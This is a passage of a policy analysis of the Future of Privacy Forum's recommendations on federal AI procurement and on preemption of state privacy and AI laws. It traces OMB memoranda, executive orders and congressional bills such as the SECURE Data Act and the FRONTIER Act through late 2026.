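| At deployment | A check by the agency that the tool suits its setting; accurate, relevant, timely and complete data | Officials check the commercial data against applicants' own documents. Applicants learn that software ranks them and what alternatives they have. |
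| Afterwards | A channel for reporting faults to the vendor; an updated privacy assessment if a later assessment relies on it | The agency repeats the comparison when the vendor changes the model, and tells the vendor about ranking errors. |

Suppose the commercial data wrongly credits one applicant with a second income, and the tool ranks her 2,600th instead of 1,400th. If she learns of the error, she can use the Privacy Act to ask the agency to correct its record, and a new ranking would put her among the 2,000. But if the vendor trained the tool on thousands of similar errors, the tool may keep underestimating the needs of people like her even after the agency corrects her record. FPF noticed this problem but offered no remedy.

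If the tool put 22% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants in the top 2,000, officials would know they had something to investigate, but FPF did not specify in its filings how large an unexplained gap should stop the purchase. It also did not ask that rejected applicants be able to appeal to a person.

### After Executive Order 14110

OMB issued its first memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, shortly before FPF sent either filing. A second, M-24-18, on procurement, followed that autumn. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and three days later he ordered OMB to revise both memoranda. OMB replaced them on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

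M-25-21 kept much of the old approach despite the revocation. It applies special rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The rent assistance tool would very likely qualify. An agency must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment and monitor the system afterwards. It must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, which is more than FPF had requested. Someone who did not work on the system must review it, but that person can be from the same agency. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

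M-25-22 is close to FPF's first recommendation on procurement. Contracts must define rights to data and intellectual property, and for high-impact systems they must allow the agency to do the testing and monitoring that M-25-21 requires. Agencies must also involve their privacy officials early. The memorandum has no separate fitness test, but the Privacy Act applies to agencies regardless.

FPF deserves little credit for the overlap, because M-24-10 already required impact assessments and testing before FPF filed. The recommendation on marginalised communities fared worst. Under M-24-10, agencies had to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination in systems that affect people's rights. Its replacement drops most of that language, though agencies must still consider civil rights and privacy. Neither 2025 memorandum rewrites the guidance on privacy impact assessments, the sole subject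 of the April 1 comments.

Some of FPF's ideas on disclosure reappeared in federal policy for a different reason. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's December memorandum on that order, M-26-04, tells agencies to obtain documentation about a model from its vendor and a way for users to report objectionable output. These requirements resemble the developer disclosures and feedback channel that FPF proposed, but they cover only large language models. Under the memorandum, an agency could buy a conventional program that ranks rent applications without asking for either.

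## Federal preemption of state AI laws: the 2025 White House submission and the debate since

The order that told OMB to revise its memoranda in January 2025 also called for a national AI Action Plan, and OSTP asked the public what should go into it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) made four recommendations:

- a baseline privacy law;
- "balanced" preemption of state privacy and AI laws;
- AI standards that industry leads and that work across borders;
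- federal investment in privacy-enhancing technologies, and standards for them.

The last two were the least contentious. On standards, FPF praised the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. FPF also wanted the government to keep working with companies and foreign institutes on how to test AI systems.

FPF named three privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation learn from data while exposing less of it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, so a hospital could hire an outside firm to analyse patient records that the firm cannot read. Federated learning trains a model where the data is stored, for example on people's phones, and collects only the adjustments to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise to results to guarantee that including or leaving out any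 one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1, so a smaller ε gives more privacy, but usually less precise results. FPF blamed slow adoption of these technologies on limited computing resources and unclear regulation.

### Doubts about "AI" as a legal category

FPF told OSTP that it was "not convinced that it is always effective to broadly regulate" artificial intelligence, because the term was quickly coming to mean most technology. It preferred to regulate the use of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. States were already using privacy laws to decide whether a social network may train a model on its users' posts without asking them, when training data counts as de-identified, and what fairness checks should apply when software helps to decide on a loan, a college place or medical treatment.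 A company needs these answers before it designs a product, and they may differ from state to state.

FPF noted that most of these questions concern businesses that deploy AI to consumers rather than the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build. This also limits the approach, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid may involve no personal data, in which case even a very strong privacy law would not apply.

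Privacy law can also get in the way of AI development. Two of its usual principles, data minimisation (collecting no more than a task requires) and purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which the company collected it), are hard to reconcile with scraping the public web or training a model on old customer records. FPF therefore wanted a flexible statute, and suggested that lawmakers "might also consider" limited exemptions for AI, safe harbours from enforcement, or regulatory sandboxes. The sandbox it had proposed to NTIA in 2023 was for working out how to comply with rules. The 2025 filing lists sandboxes alongside exemptions as ways to promote innovation, which suggests that FPF had become more willing to relax the rules themselves.

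A few weeks later, EPIC (2025) took nearly the opposite view, urging a House working group to centre any federal privacy law on data minimisation. EPIC's approach would generally prevent a company from training on years of customers' messages without new permission, while FPF's filing does not settle whether a company could do so.

### Which state laws should yield

FPF's argument for preemption runs as follows:

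1. Personal data once meant mainly records with a name on them. It now includes IP addresses, device identifiers and signals from connected products, and most commercial use of it crosses state lines.
2. Companies therefore find it hard, and sometimes impossible, to follow a different standard in each state or to rework an AI system they have already developed for the whole country.
3. A federal law should set uniform rules for most uses of personal data. If comparable state laws stayed in force, it would only add another set of rules.
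4. Congress should therefore override omnibus state privacy and AI laws, provided that a "strong federal framework" replaces them.
5. The United States could then press the European Union and others to move towards its standard. At present, FPF said, states like California and Colorado are in effect shaping global policy.

Stacey Gray, one of the filing's two signatories, had developed much of this reasoning in two 2021 staff analyses, both of which the filing cites. The first, Future of Privacy Forum's *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*, surveyed 12 federal privacy laws passed between 1968 and 2003. Gray concluded that even "floor or ceiling" is too simple a description of how Congress handles preemption. The credit reporting law, for instance, overrides state rules on particular subjects and fixes the meaning of one key term nationwide. The telemarketing law overrides some procedural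 standards but lets states ban certain calls.

Gray suggested four factors that, politics aside, explain these choices: whether the country agrees on which practices are harmful, how detailed the federal law is, whether the business is national or local, and whether the data reveals where a person lives. The last explains why Congress treated email and telephone marketing differently. A home telephone number showed which state its owner lived in when Congress wrote the telemarketing law in 1991, but an email address does not, so an email sender would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules.

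The children's online privacy law fits this theory poorly. It governs websites that operate nationally and often don't know where a child lives, yet it overrides only "inconsistent" state liability. Gray's factors explain why Congress might want uniform rules for online data, but they do not show that Congress has always thought such rules necessary.

FPF also warned OSTP against preempting too much, again because "AI" and "personal data" can cover so many technologies. It identified three risks:

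- Companies could gain immunity from general law, such as product liability, negligence, contract and civil rights law.
- Congress could wipe out hundreds of narrow state protections, on subjects from library records to AI-generated robocalls. FPF wanted these to survive unless federal law offers comparable protection.
- Congress could disrupt long-standing state rules on health and financial data, on which people rely and in which companies have invested.

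FPF believes some matters should stay with the states because they concern the physical use or local governance of technology. It would let states ban facial recognition in shops or require signs announcing it, and oversee AI in their own agencies, police forces and schools.

Gray's second paper for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Navigating Preemption through the Lens of Existing State Privacy Laws*, sorts state privacy law into seven groups: laws that supplement federal rules for sectors such as health, general consumer protection laws, court-made law, rules for state government, omnibus and other broadly applicable laws, old and narrow statutes, and newer laws on topics such as biometrics and drones. She recommends that Congress consider each group and use a savings clause, which lists the laws a statute leaves in force, to protect what it wants to keep.

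Applied to five kinds of state rule, FPF's position gives these results:

| State rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Omnibus privacy law | Yields to a strong federal law | Both would regulate the same national businesses |
| Crime of sharing sexual deepfakes | Stays unless federal law offers comparable protection | FPF names it among the narrow laws to protect |
| Library-records law | Stays on the same condition | It is narrow and local |
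| Ban on facial recognition in shops | Stays | It governs the use of technology in a physical place |
| Frontier-model safety law | Probably stays until Congress passes comparable safety rules | Inference: the filing does not settle this case |

In May 2025, two months after FPF filed, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. Whether the Act is "comparable" to a given state law would depend on details such as whether the state also lets victims sue.

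The limits of the rule for shops are unclear. FPF's filing clearly protects a state ban on the cameras, because the ban regulates what happens on the premises. It may not protect the Illinois biometric law, whose consent rule looks more like regulation of a data flow.

The frontier-model laws of California and New York came after the filing. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, a set of conference slides by an FPF employee and an IAPP colleague, describe them as covering developers that pass thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million. These developers must publish transparency reports, adopt a governance framework and report safety incidents. FPF's point about AI development on a national scale favours preempting such laws, since training a model is not tied to any one state. But a federal privacy law would not replace these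 requirements, and FPF's condition for overriding narrower laws was a comparable federal protection.

### Preemption before a federal law

The first big proposal in Congress lacked the federal framework that FPF had made a condition for preemption. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws about AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, according to McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The Center for American Progress reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill that November, but preemption did not become law that way either.

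State privacy authorities had opposed the moratorium in a letter that the California Privacy Protection Agency published. They called it "highly unusual" for Congress to override the states where no corresponding federal law exists, and warned of a regulatory vacuum. FPF's position is the same on this point. California's agency differs from FPF on what should happen once a federal law exists. It also opposes full preemption by a federal privacy statute, arguing that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress. The agency has an interest in keeping its own powers, but the slow progress of federal privacy bills supports its argument.

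FPF does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium. It also does not appear to have answered OSTP's next request for comments, due by 27 October, on which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI (OSTP, 2025).

The White House then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) describes a two-stage plan, with lawsuits and agency action first and broader legislation later. According to Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push*, the order exempted child safety, most data centre rules and states' own purchase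 and use of AI from its planned legislation, and left room for further exemptions. FPF had also asked to protect states' control over their own use of AI, along with much that the order did not name, including civil rights law and the narrow privacy statutes.

In January 2026, a coalition asked for temporary preemption before a federal framework exists. The practical argument for this is that companies would otherwise spend money complying with state rules that Congress may soon replace. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, describes a similar problem for firms that have invested heavily in state-specific programmes, which may have to work out which controls would survive a federal law. But temporary preemption would fail FPF's central condition from the first day and leave people without the state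 protections in the meantime. Congress might also extend it instead of finishing the replacement.

Some supporters of preemption shared that condition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) claims that the moratorium fight produced a consensus against preempting state laws without a national framework, but the January coalition shows that not everyone agreed.

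The White House published its proposed framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", as Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint* explains, and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) lists children's safety, intellectual property, innovation and AI literacy among the framework's main concerns. A baseline privacy law, FPF's first request, is not on that list. EPIC called the recommendations vague in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* and pointed out that they changed no existing law. FPF appears to have taken no public position on either the December order or the March framework.

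In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The FTC's theory is that a state ban on discriminatory results may push a developer to alter accurate output, which would deceive consumers and so violate Section 5. This comes close to the first risk FPF described, because it would use a consumer protection statute to weaken civil rights rules. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Gray's survey partly supports that objection, since she found several privacy laws in which Congress explicitly gave an agency a role in deciding which state laws the statute overrides. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled on challenges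 from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The SECURE Data Act

Congress was also working on a privacy law. In February 2025 a Republican working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for advice, and most of the public responses favored a ceiling, meaning that states could not set stricter rules. IAPP's *Federal privacy law analysis of comments to the House privacy working group* (2025) counts 35 comments for a ceiling and nine for a floor, which would let states go further, although its full tally exceeds its stated total of 45 comments. It mentions no comment from FPF, which may have replied privately or not at all.

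The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the group that a patchwork of fifty state laws would cost the economy $1 trillion. EPIC answered that at least nine federal privacy laws already set minimum standards that states can exceed. It also argued that a weak federal law would be worse than none because it would "cement the current status quo."

The group's bill, the SECURE Data Act, appeared on 22 April 2026. Matthew Reisman, FPF's vice president for US policy, responded in *FPF on the Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement Over*. He called a federal privacy law overdue but neither endorsed nor opposed this one. He took no position on preemption itself, asking only which state provisions are "essential protections" and which are mere variation.

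Reisman added that the privacy laws of twenty-one states had "generally converged around a common framework". That is in tension with FPF's case for preemption, which in both 2022 and 2025 relied on differences among state laws. If most of the laws are alike, complying with all of them costs less than the Chamber's figure implies. The argument is stronger for the recent amendments on health, location and children's data, where Reisman noted that states have taken different approaches.

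FPF staff's own analysis, *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, was more specific and placed the bill close to the narrower state laws, such as Kentucky's and Utah's. The bill does not require impact assessments, although all but three of the states with omnibus privacy laws do, and individuals could not sue under it. It forbids companies to process data in violation of federal anti-discrimination law, but the FTC could not enforce that ban itself and would have to refer cases to other agencies.

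The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. FPF's staff thought this could override the Illinois biometric law, Washington's health data law, children's privacy laws and California's system for deleting data held by brokers, although courts would have to decide case by case. The Supreme Court read similar wording broadly in 1992, when it held that a federal law overriding state rules "relating to" air fares also stopped states from policing deceptive fare advertisements under general consumer law. Measured against FPF's 2025 filing, the bill would set uniform rules but run at least the second risk, that of removing narrow protections without comparable replacements. The FPF staff's description makes it doubtful that the bill is the "strong" law FPF required.

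More than a dozen Democratic state attorneys general urged Congress to reject the SECURE Data Act, saying it would shrink the rights of over 100 million Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* ranks the bill below every privacy law the group has evaluated. A week after the attorneys general wrote, John Joyce, a lead sponsor of the bill, gave the keynote speech at FPF's annual Washington forum, according to Garvin's *FPF’s 2026 DC Privacy Forum* (2026). Officials from two state attorneys general's offices also spoke there, and Joyce's invitation does not by itself mean that FPF endorses the bill.

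### The Obernolte–Trahan bill and the position in December 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate draft bill that would have stopped states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development". States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to Rozen (2026), in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*. The ban would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

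FPF does not appear to have taken a position on the draft, though others did so immediately. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy declined to support it in its *STATEMENT* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

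The two members' bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more precise. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its savings clauses would preserve general law, state rules on deploying or using AI, laws that protect children, and states' control over what they buy. It comes closest of the federal AI proposals since 2025 to the method Gray recommended, because it defines what it overrides and lists much of what it leaves alone. It also addresses the frontier-model laws that FPF's filing left unsettled.

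On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which EPIC has long sought in privacy law. The reasoning in FPF's filing weighs against a floor for omnibus laws, because companies would still have to follow the strictest states' laws as well as the federal one. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. A court might find that difficult if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but fewer of them.

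By the end of November, Congress had not enacted a baseline privacy law or a general preemption of state AI laws. The SECURE Data Act was still under consideration in late July, according to Johnson (2026) in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills*. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control the House. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties, even with all three branches of government involved.
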